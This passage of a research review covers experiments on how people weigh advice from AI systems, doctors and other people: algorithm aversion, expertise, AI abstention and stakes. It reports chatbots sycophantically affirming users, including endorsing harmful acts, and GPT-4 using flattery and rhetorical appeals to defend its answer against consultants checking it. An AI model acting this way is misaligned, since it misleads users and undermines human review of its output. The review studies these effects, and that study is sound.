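Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, because past sales can be analyzed statistically and the forecast concerns a product rather than a person. MIT Sloan lists it among the tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. The song-chart experiment by Logg and colleagues used a similar task, and people also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to advice from other participants.

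The prediction is less certain when the alternative is a specialist. In the forecasting study by Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, people gave a human expert more weight than a statistical method. The framework can accommodate this result, since a shopkeeper may think AI is more capable than a stranger but less capable than a sales manager with twenty years in the trade. But then whether "AI is more capable than humans" holds for sales forecasting depends on which humans are meant.

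Choosing a cancer treatment fails the second condition and perhaps the first. MIT Sloan gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where people are reluctant to rely on AI, even though it has proved at least as good as doctors, because they feel the task requires attention to them as individuals. Choosing a treatment depends more on the patient's own circumstances than diagnosis does, such as which side effects they could live with and who would look after them. The framework therefore implies that many patients would prefer an oncologist's recommendation even if they accepted that the AI system was more accurate. One of the pooled studies, by Yokoi and colleagues (2021), found that people trusted AI less than a doctor to make treatment decisions. The high stakes of cancer may also have a separate effect on how much weight patients give AI advice.

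A treatment decision also includes questions more like a sales forecast, such as the chance that the tumour will return within five years. A patient could accept the AI system's estimate of that chance and still reject its recommendation. The framework doesn't rule this out, but its evidence has only one rating per context, so it can't show how people treat the separate parts of a decision.

People involved in the same decision may also see the task differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who regards ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants consider their applications very personal. A doctor estimating risk for a long list of patients may see the task as the recruiter does. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, British general practitioners (family doctors) gave a cancer risk algorithm's estimates an average weight of 0.54,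 which is high for any advice experiment.

### Difficult questions and distant advice

Questions within a single kind of task can vary in difficulty. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and estimated again. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

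On hard photographs, participants were less confident and less accurate, and they gave all advice more weight, by about 0.15 in the first experiment. Labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised its weight by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. This extra increase on hard photographs was almost the same size in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where each person saw both labels, the algorithm label had a clear advantage only on hard photographs.

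When tasks are harder, people are much more willing to take advice from anyone, but only slightly more likely to favour AI. This second effect is disputed. Bogert and colleagues note that Logg's team found no effect of difficulty, and that another study found people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Bogert's team attributes its own result to varying difficulty more strongly and precisely.

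The extra weight is sensible when a question adds more to the decision-maker's error than to the advisor's, according to the benchmark formula for combining two estimates. For example, a dense crowd may be hard for a person to count but not for a trained algorithm. An unusual house with few comparable sales nearby is hard for both the buyer and the AI system to value, so the buyer's own uncertainty is no reason to give more weight to the system's valuation.

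When people are unsure, their initial answer is often far from the advice, and earlier experiments found that people give distant advice less weight. One explanation is that people dismiss opinions that are extreme compared with their own, so beyond some point a larger gap moves them less. The other is that a larger gap always moves them further, but each increase in the gap adds less movement than the last.

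The experiment with the cancer risk algorithm supports the second. 157 GPs read descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients and estimated each one's chance of having bowel cancer. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Their first estimates differed from the algorithm's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and they moved 10.2 points toward it. The doctors kept moving further as the gap grew. Each extra point of disagreement moved them about 0.8 points further when the gap was small and about 0.6 points further when it was 50 points.

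In an earlier study, 15 GPs saw actors posing as patients, and the experienced doctors among them said they ignored a cancer algorithm when it contradicted them. The 157 doctors in the later study did leave their estimates unchanged in 29% of answers, but they adopted the algorithm's figure outright in 27%.

The doctors also changed their estimates less when they were more certain, as indicated by a narrower range around their first estimate. Half the doctors read that, in a validation study, the algorithm had correctly told cancer patients from other patients about 90% of the time, but this had no detectable effect on how much they changed their estimates. All the advice came from the algorithm, so the study can't show how the doctors would have treated a colleague's estimates.

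### Mistakes and how trust recovers

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often abandon a model after seeing its mistakes, but they measured bets rather than how far people moved toward advice. The third photograph experiment comes closer to measuring how mistakes affect that movement. For half of the questions, the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. The reduction was larger for the algorithm, consistent with the theory of algorithm aversion, but only by about 0.035, and participants still gave the algorithm more weight than the crowd overall.

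The small penalty is surprising because an estimate of 200 for a photograph of 100 people ought to look wrong, at least on the easy photographs. But nobody told the participants that the advice was wrong, so they had to notice it themselves.

Han and Ko (2025) made the error explicit in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, which reports two studies of South Korean adults who had invested in funds. In the first, 189 people read the same recommendation, attributed either to certified experts with over ten years' experience or to an AI "robo-advisor". They rated the AI higher on trust (4.79 against 4.44 on a seven-point scale) and on their intention to rely on it (4.63 against 4.12). This differs from the pattern in which experts match or beat AI, but participants were rating an imaginary advisor.

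In the second study, 294 people received three rounds of advice. In the second round, some learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Trust fell sharply, and the error accounted for about 14% of the variation in how trust changed. Some participants then read an explanation of the loss, including a decline in biotech shares and the risk of concentrating investments in one sector. Their trust recovered, and there was some evidence that it rose above its starting level. People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more over the later rounds.

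No one in the second study received advice from a human, so Han and Ko can't show that people forgive an AI less readily than a person. They also measured trust and intentions, but not how closely people followed the next recommendation.

An explanation can restore trust without improving the advisor. If a flaw in the system caused the loss, reading a fluent account of falling biotech shares makes an investor no safer in the next round. Investors can also lose too much trust after a single loss, which is weak evidence of bad advice because even an excellent advisor will sometimes recommend a fund that loses money. How much trust should return depends on whether the explanation contains information about when the system fails.

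Other ways to reduce aversion to algorithms address the belief that algorithms don't learn from their mistakes, which participants held in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst's team. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites research in which people became less averse after seeing that an algorithm could learn. It also cites later work by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which giving people a little control over an imperfect algorithm's output reduced their aversion. Evidence that an algorithm learns gives people some reason to expect better advice in future, but a little control over its output does so only if they use that control well.

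### The decision-maker's expertise

The national security professionals in one of Logg's experiments gave little weight to advice from any source. Among doctors, expertise seems to affect what they think of AI advice more than how much they use it. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were inaccurate. Human experts had prepared all eight, but half the doctors read that the suggestions came from an AI system, and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

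The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Whichever source the label named, the radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better.

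Of the radiologists, 28% got both cases with wrong advice wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both wrong susceptible to bad advice, but some of them might have missed the diagnosis without any advice. No doctor in the experiment read an X-ray unaided or gave an answer before seeing the advice, so it is uncertain how much harm the bad advice did.

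The radiologists' ratings are therefore a poor guide to their behaviour, and the mismatch is the reverse of the one in the health-plan ratings, where people praised AI advice more readily than they followed it. Gaube and colleagues consider whether the difference in ratings was too small to affect a diagnosis, or whether the radiologists gave the answer they thought their profession expected.

A third possibility is that people inspect AI advice more carefully and then reach the same conclusion. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people, who were not required to have medical training, looked at X-rays of limbs and agreed or disagreed with advice on whether a bone was broken. They took 90 milliseconds longer when the advice came from "AI" than when it came from "other participants", but they agreed with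 both equally often. The researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold and then respond. The threshold was higher for AI advice, but evidence built up at the same speed. In a second experiment, people were still more cautious with AI advice when the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

The doctors in Gaube's experiment had real expertise, but in other settings people's belief in their own expertise may matter more than the expertise itself. The clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment on AI systems that don't always give an answer.

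### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

Developers can design an AI system to withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked how this affects people's response to the advice they do receive. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They picked an option, read an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the system had been right.

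The system advised about half the participants on every decision. For the rest, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the middle four. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Self-rated expertise | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes declined |
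|---|---|---|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of the system declining to give advice differed significantly between the two groups, but the fall among people with lower self-rated expertise was not statistically significant on its own. The rise among self-rated experts reflects a drop in acceptance among the experts who received advice every time. In cases where their first answer was wrong, the two sets of experts accepted advice at similar rates before the system first declined (57% and 61%). Acceptance then fell to 41% among those who always received advice, but was 67% among those whose system sometimes declined.

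Wolczynski and colleagues propose that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling the system's advice with their own judgement. Experts reported less mental effort when the system sometimes declined to give advice, while other participants reported no change. But the team estimates that this reduction in effort raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained. In cases where this system declined, the other one recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well. The team tested whether this had annoyed the experts and found no support for that explanation.

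The system declined at random and its advice was never wrong, so the experiment shows how people react to selectivity itself. But participants had read that the system would give advice when its input was likely to help. If a real system declined when its input was unlikely to help, the advice it did give would be better, and accepting more of it would be justified. If it declined for some other reason, experts might accept just as much of its advice.

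The response also depended on people's belief in their own ability, not their actual ability. When the team replaced self-rated expertise with the accuracy of people's first answers, the difference between the groups disappeared. On this evidence, a house buyer who wrongly thinks she knows the market would behave like one who does know it.

### Advice that shares the person's reasons

For many major decisions, people want to know an advisor's reasons as well as its recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors.

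Suppose a parent who cares most about family is offered a promotion that would mean less time with the children. One advisor says to turn it down because being present is a way of caring for them. A second also says to turn it down, but so that the parent is free to take a bigger offer later. A third says to take it because the extra money will help care for the children in the long run.

When asked which advisor they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it rests on something they care about. If so, a sycophantic chatbot, which simply affirms the user's view, is not giving some users the advice they would prefer.

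These results call for caution because two of the three advisors recommended the decision that fitted the person's values. They split the votes for that decision and together received 60%. The researchers also inferred that decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. A parent who ranks family first may still want the promotion, and only the third advisor agreed with that parent.

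The preference also faded when people chose an advisor for new tasks. Compared with their earlier choices, the balance shifted by 13 percentage points from the advisor that shared only their reasons toward the one that shared both their reasons and their conclusion, leaving no clear favourite. People also refused AI help more often as its role grew. They chose no advisor in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them. Park and colleagues measured which advisor people chose, so someone who picked the dissenting advisor might still have given its recommendation no weight.

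### Which moderators follow the quality of the advice

Some of these conditions affect how much weight the advice deserves, while others affect only how much people give it. People respond to the quality of advice when they can check it against something in front of them. The participants who looked for broken bones on X-rays agreed with correct advice 82% of the time and with incorrect advice 26% of the time, though the researchers had chosen the X-rays partly because the fractures were easy to see. Radiologists lowered their ratings for inaccurate advice more than the less specialised physicians did. An advisor's past mistakes are also evidence about its quality, if people see enough of them and compare them with the alternative advisor's mistakes.

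A question's difficulty justifies giving AI advice more weight only if the AI answers it better than the person would. A large gap between the advice and the person's own view shows that at least one is wrong, but usually not which one.

Most of the other effects appeared while the quality of the advice stayed the same. When Gaube and colleagues changed only the label on a diagnosis, radiologists' opinion of it changed. Wolczynski and colleagues kept every recommendation sound, but acceptance still depended on how often the system had declined to answer and how expert people considered themselves. Telling GPs how accurate the cancer algorithm was gave them a good reason to change how much weight they gave it, but this had no detectable effect.

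The wish for personal treatment is the hardest to classify. A patient may prefer an oncologist because the AI system doesn't know that she lives alone or that she reacted badly to an earlier drug. She is judging the quality of the advice, perhaps correctly. Another patient may have given the system every relevant fact and still want a person to decide. That patient may be turning down more accurate advice, but could have good reasons unrelated to accuracy. The pooled studies don't separate these two kinds of preference.

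## How conversation with a chatbot changes advice-taking

In most experiments so far, the advice was a number, a label or a short recommendation, and the decision-maker could not talk to the advisor. Someone who asks a chatbot about a house or an operation gets reasons along with the recommendation. They can also raise objections and describe their circumstances, and the chatbot can respond to both.

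Yaniv argued that people discount advice partly because they see an advisor's conclusion but not the reasons for it. If he was right, giving reasons should affect how people take advice. People seem to notice when the reasons are poor. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. But bad justifications are hard to spot on an unfamiliar subject. A first-time buyer may recognize that "it feels right" is a weak reason to choose a house, yet be unable to judge a confident paragraph about subsidence.

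Tailoring advice to the user may matter less than expected. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version with summaries of their earlier chats, some a version with a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and some a version with no information about them. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, although personalisation did affect how receptive they were to advice. They also cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that tailoring political arguments to the reader had a small effect compared with changing the model's size or training. A chatbot can also adapt to users more crudely, by agreeing with what they already think.

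### A donation decision discussed with an AI or a stranger

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI and human advisors in live text chats. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told everyone which kind of advisor they had, and gave the AI and human advisors similar instructions. Participants with an advisor also stated a preference before the chat and could change it later. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisors.

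| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation (95% confidence interval) | £25.8 (21.9–29.7) | £28.3 (24.5–32.2) | £30.4 (26.2–34.5) |
| Confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| Advisor's rationality, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 4.5 | – |
| Advisor's trustworthiness, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.4 | – |
| Chats in which the advisor affirmed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
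| Chats in which the advisor suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Words written by the advisor | 525 | 65 | – |

Participants rated the AI much more highly than the human, by close to a full standard deviation for rationality (d = 0.98), trustworthiness (0.92) and how convincing the advice was (0.91). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had talked to the AI would give a higher rating than one who had talked to a human about three quarters of the time. The chat logs help explain the difference, because they show that the AI was more likely to give facts about the charity, say what it would do and justify its recommendation.

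Donations did not differ significantly among the three groups, and the two groups with advisors still did not differ after the researchers accounted for people's initial preferences. Those preferences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in final donations. Compared with participants who had a human advisor, those with an AI advisor said the advice had changed their minds slightly more, but this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who doubted that their human advisor was human.

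Maier and colleagues suggest that donations stayed the same because the two kinds of advisor recommended nearly the same amounts. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.7, and they attribute this to the model accommodating the user's point of view. Testing the model only with direct questions would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of what it would advise in conversation.

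The result is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it may sound. People who talked to the AI gave £4.6 less than people who talked to nobody, with a margin of error of about £5.7, so the true effect could be anything from a £10 reduction (a third of the average donation) to a £1 increase. The team's Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between AI and no advice by only about 2 to 1, and no difference between AI and human advice by about 5 to 1. Averages can also hide cases where some people give more and others give less. However, in earlier work by Babin and Chauhan, which Maier and colleagues cite, people who received one-way advice in economic games preferred human advice to AI advice and behaved more generously after it.

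The human advisors were also a weak stand-in for professionals. They were other participants, recruited online, who wrote 65 words on average and often gave no recommendation. An oncologist or a surveyor would have more to say, and the AI's advantage in the ratings might shrink or reverse, as it did in the weight-of-advice experiments with experts. Despite the researchers' assurances, 36% of people with a human advisor did not believe that they were talking to a human, but excluding them did not change the main results. The experiment also covered only one choice, which had no correct answer and involved money that participants would probably never win. In a British trial of advice on health, careers and relationships, many people did report following a chatbot's advice.

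### Advisors that take the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Maier and colleagues counted a chat as affirming if the advisor approved of the participant's plan or simply built on it. By this measure, the AI was far more sycophantic than the human advisors. Most of the humans who didn't affirm the plan were neutral. Only 3% of the human advisors openly challenged it, and the AI never did. The AI also wrote eight times as many words, which gave it more chances to say something affirming.

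Participants noticed the agreement, rating the AI's advice as closer to their initial opinion, and didn't seem to mind it. Whichever advisor they had, those who saw more agreement were less likely to feel that the advisor was trying to manipulate them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured affirmation on a larger scale. They gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages about things people had done or planned to do:

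| Messages | Number | Models that endorsed the action, on average | Human endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% higher than humans | 39% |
| Posts on a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | Not measured |

The rates for general requests and harmful acts leave out replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority. For a typical model, only about 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests counted. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues picked posts where the vote had gone against the writer. The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, appears to average the gaps in the first two rows, which would make it a difference in percentage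 points.

Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where users expect one another to be argumentative. In an earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote that the human replies to general requests came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. A friend might well be gentler than either, and Maier and colleagues cite research in which people's advice also leaned toward what the advice-seeker already thought. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit has its own norms, but report that their result on the forum posts held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead.

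The donation experiment helps settle the matter because its human advisors were ordinary participants in private chats. They affirmed the plan in nearly half of their chats, so humans are less critical than Reddit suggests, but the AI affirmed it much more often. The comparison covers only one model and one question, and both keeping the money and giving it away were respectable choices.

### What affirmation does to the person asking

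Cheng and colleagues' three experiments, which the dispute over Reddit does not affect, compared affirming replies with critical ones. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit by someone whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the writer or the readers. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either affirming or critical. The affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

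| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after affirmation rather than criticism | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smaller but still substantial when people discussed their own lives, with the live chat shifting belief in being right by about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. This may be because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective.

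People preferred a chatbot that affirmed them to one that was critical. They rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they also rated the two versions as equally objective. This may be partly because the affirming replies were not worded like flattery. When one user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied in measured, almost academic language that his behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

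Participants rated a reply higher in quality and trusted it more when they thought a person had written it, but affirmation shifted their judgement by about as much whether the reply was labelled as human or AI. In the donation experiment, by contrast, people's ratings favoured the AI. The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues changed only the label, while the human advisors in the donation experiment wrote their own advice. People may start with a preference for human advice but lose it when that advice is only two short sentences.

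The experiments have no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than from affirmation making them more self-righteous. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong. Participants who came away surer of being right may have been right, but affirmation from a chatbot that affirms nearly everyone is little evidence of that.

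### Confidence without a change of mind

Affirmation can do harm even when it changes no decision. Suppose a patient is leaning toward an operation and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the right choice. How much an advisor's agreement should reassure her depends on how much likelier the advisor is to agree when she is right than when she is wrong:

new odds of being right = old odds × (chance of agreement if right / chance of agreement if wrong)

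Her starting odds of being right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If an independent doctor gets such questions right 80% of the time, the doctor's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and her chance of being right rises to 86%. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of patients who are right and 80% of those who are wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so her chance rises to just 63%. If she treats the chatbot's agreement like an independent doctor's, she will be 86% confident when she should be 63%. She plans to have the operation in either case, so an experiment that recorded only her choice would show no effect from the chatbot.

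The difference matters once she sees a doctor who disagrees. If that doctor is also right 80% of the time, the disagreement should divide her odds by 4. If she started at 63%, she drops to 30% and calls off the operation, but if she started at 86%, she drops only to 60% and goes ahead. At 86%, she may also never see the doctor, because she has less reason to wait six weeks for an appointment.

No chatbot experiment has yet shown this whole sequence. The closest evidence comes from the simpler estimation tasks and the GP study. In the estimation tasks, agreement could raise people's confidence without changing their estimates. The GPs moved less toward the cancer algorithm's advice when they were more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people more sure of themselves, but it also changed what they intended to do. In the donation experiment, affirmation was common and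 choices stayed the same, but confidence did not differ significantly between people who had talked to an AI, a human or nobody.

### Accepting answers that are wrong

Many people ask a chatbot before they have formed any view for it to affirm. They can still decide that they don't know enough to act on its answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how often people do this when the answer is likely to be wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong.

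| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of "I don't know" or similar, second experiment | 44% | 3% |
| Correct answers, pooled across experiments without payment for accuracy | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Confidence from 0 to 100, third experiment, without payment | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People with the AI got far fewer questions right than people without it. If they had used it only for questions they couldn't answer, they would have got as many right, so some must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for the AI's wrong one. "I don't know" answers fell just as steeply in the last experiment, where people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

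Small payments for accuracy helped a little. In the fourth experiment, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. People with access to the AI declined 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents a question on average. People without it declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time, so they lost about half a cent.

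Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants could not have known that in advance. Chatbots answer many film questions correctly, and several leading models often got all but the hardest of these six right. Relying on the AI usually led to wrong answers here, but it may have been a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar tool. Participants' confidence of 76 out of 100 in answers they had not checked is harder to defend. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. In that case, relying on the AI instead would often be sensible. In most of these experiments, the AI's answer was also a fixed text, so people could not ask follow-up questions.

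In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them talk to a chatbot as much as they liked. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions, varied at random, made the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

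In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was programmed to be correct and 32% when it was programmed to be wrong.

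Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, and keeps thinking about the rest. The rate at which people followed wrong answers is only partial evidence of surrender. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. The rate would also include anyone who checked the explanation and found it convincing. The clearest sign that the chatbot misled people is the fall in accuracy from 46% to 32%.

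The chatbot also did some good. When it was right on half of the puzzles, people who had it scored about 51% overall, roughly five points more than people working alone. But their confidence was about 12 points higher, and it did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately. They were more likely to be correct when they felt surer, but they were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

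People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and in the first experiment people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A person choosing a cancer treatment has plenty of reason to get it right, but won't learn after each question whether the chatbot was correct.

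Participants in the experiments that found egocentric discounting usually recorded their own estimate first, which may be why those findings seem to conflict with these results. Here, participants could ask before they had an answer to defend, as people with a chatbot on their phone can. The films and puzzles also offered few of the cues that might make a patient suspicious, such as a recommendation that ignores a drug allergy.

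### Challenging the chatbot

A cautious user might question a chatbot's answer to catch mistakes. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied professionals who did this in their paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, the team analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and they tried to check its analysis by asking for justification or pointing out problems.

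The model defended its original answer more strongly the harder the consultants pushed. It first added statistics and other supporting material. If a consultant kept pressing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. With further questions, its replies included a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Each of these can look like a proper response to criticism. A reply that concedes a small error and shows a new calculation seems more careful than the last one, even if it supports the same wrong recommendation. Randazzo warns that this undermines the common practice of having a person review AI output, because the reviewer may be persuaded or worn down.

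The evidence has clear limits. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, which suggests that the 72 were the ones who tried to check the model's work. Consultants who chose to challenge GPT-4 may have had different conversations from those who didn't, and Walsh describes how the model replied but not how many consultants gave in. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task has a correct answer. If it doesn't, the model's persistence may have been no worse than a consultant defending a reasonable choice. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a current one might concede more readily, though that wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because a chatbot that concedes to every objection will also abandon correct answers.

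A chatbot can flatter a person without changing its advice. When the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it told them that their assessment was correct but kept the same recommendation. Whether a chatbot defends its own answer or sides with the user may also depend on who proposed the plan. The consultants were questioning the model's plan, whereas Cheng and colleagues' users described something they had done or wanted to do, which the models tended to support. In both situations, the models added support for the plan already under discussion. No experiment has varied who proposes the plan while keeping the model and the decision the same.

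A patient who doubts a chatbot's recommendation to have an operation and asks whether it is sure may get more arguments for the operation. These arguments may be good, and she should consider them. But they come from the source she was trying to check, so they should reassure her much less than the same conclusion from a doctor who had not seen the chat.

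## Whether people rely on AI less when the stakes are high

When researchers ask people to choose between an algorithm and a human expert, people tend to choose the algorithm less often as the stakes rise. But when researchers ask people what they did after talking to a chatbot, they mostly don't find that people relied on it less when the stakes were higher. These results are hard to compare, partly because "high stakes" can mean several things.

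A decision may be hard to reverse, costly if it goes wrong, or personal, meaning that the right choice depends on the person's own values and relationships. These features often occur together, as in buying a house, but not always. A poor savings account costs its owner money, but the owner can switch next month. A message ending a relationship is personal and hard to take back, even though it costs nothing to send.

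High stakes are a reason to put more effort into checking, because each avoided mistake prevents more harm, especially if the decision is hard to reverse. They are not in themselves a reason to give AI advice less weight. In the benchmark formula for combining two estimates, the best weight depends on how accurate each party is, so it stays the same even if every error does a hundred times as much harm. AI advice is less reliable when the decision is personal and the system doesn't know what the person wants. Some people also want personal treatment for its own sake.

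### Choosing between an algorithm and a human expert

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, had 143 students at a German university imagine running a business. Each student read about one of six services, rated how serious the decision was from 0 to 10, and then chose either an algorithm or human experts to carry out the service. They knew the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which depended on a card drawn from a pack of ten.

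| Service | Average rating of seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

The algorithm was the better choice every time, but 49.3% of students turned it down for the three more serious services, compared with 29.2% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people usually think harder about important decisions and the two success rates were easy to compare.

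Avoiding a better algorithm does the most damage where the decision is most serious:

expected avoidable loss = share who choose the human × 0.10 × cost of a failure

The 0.10 is the difference between the two success rates. In 1,000 serious decisions, students' choices would lead to about 49 avoidable failures, against about 29 in 1,000 trivial ones. If a failed MRI reading is a hundred times as bad as a disappointing meal, the avoidable loss is about 170 times as large in the serious decisions. Most of that difference comes from how much worse each failure is, so the damage would be concentrated in serious decisions even if people avoided algorithms equally often in both. The students' extra reluctance to use algorithms in serious decisions adds to the damage, which Filiz and colleagues call the tragedy of algorithm aversion.

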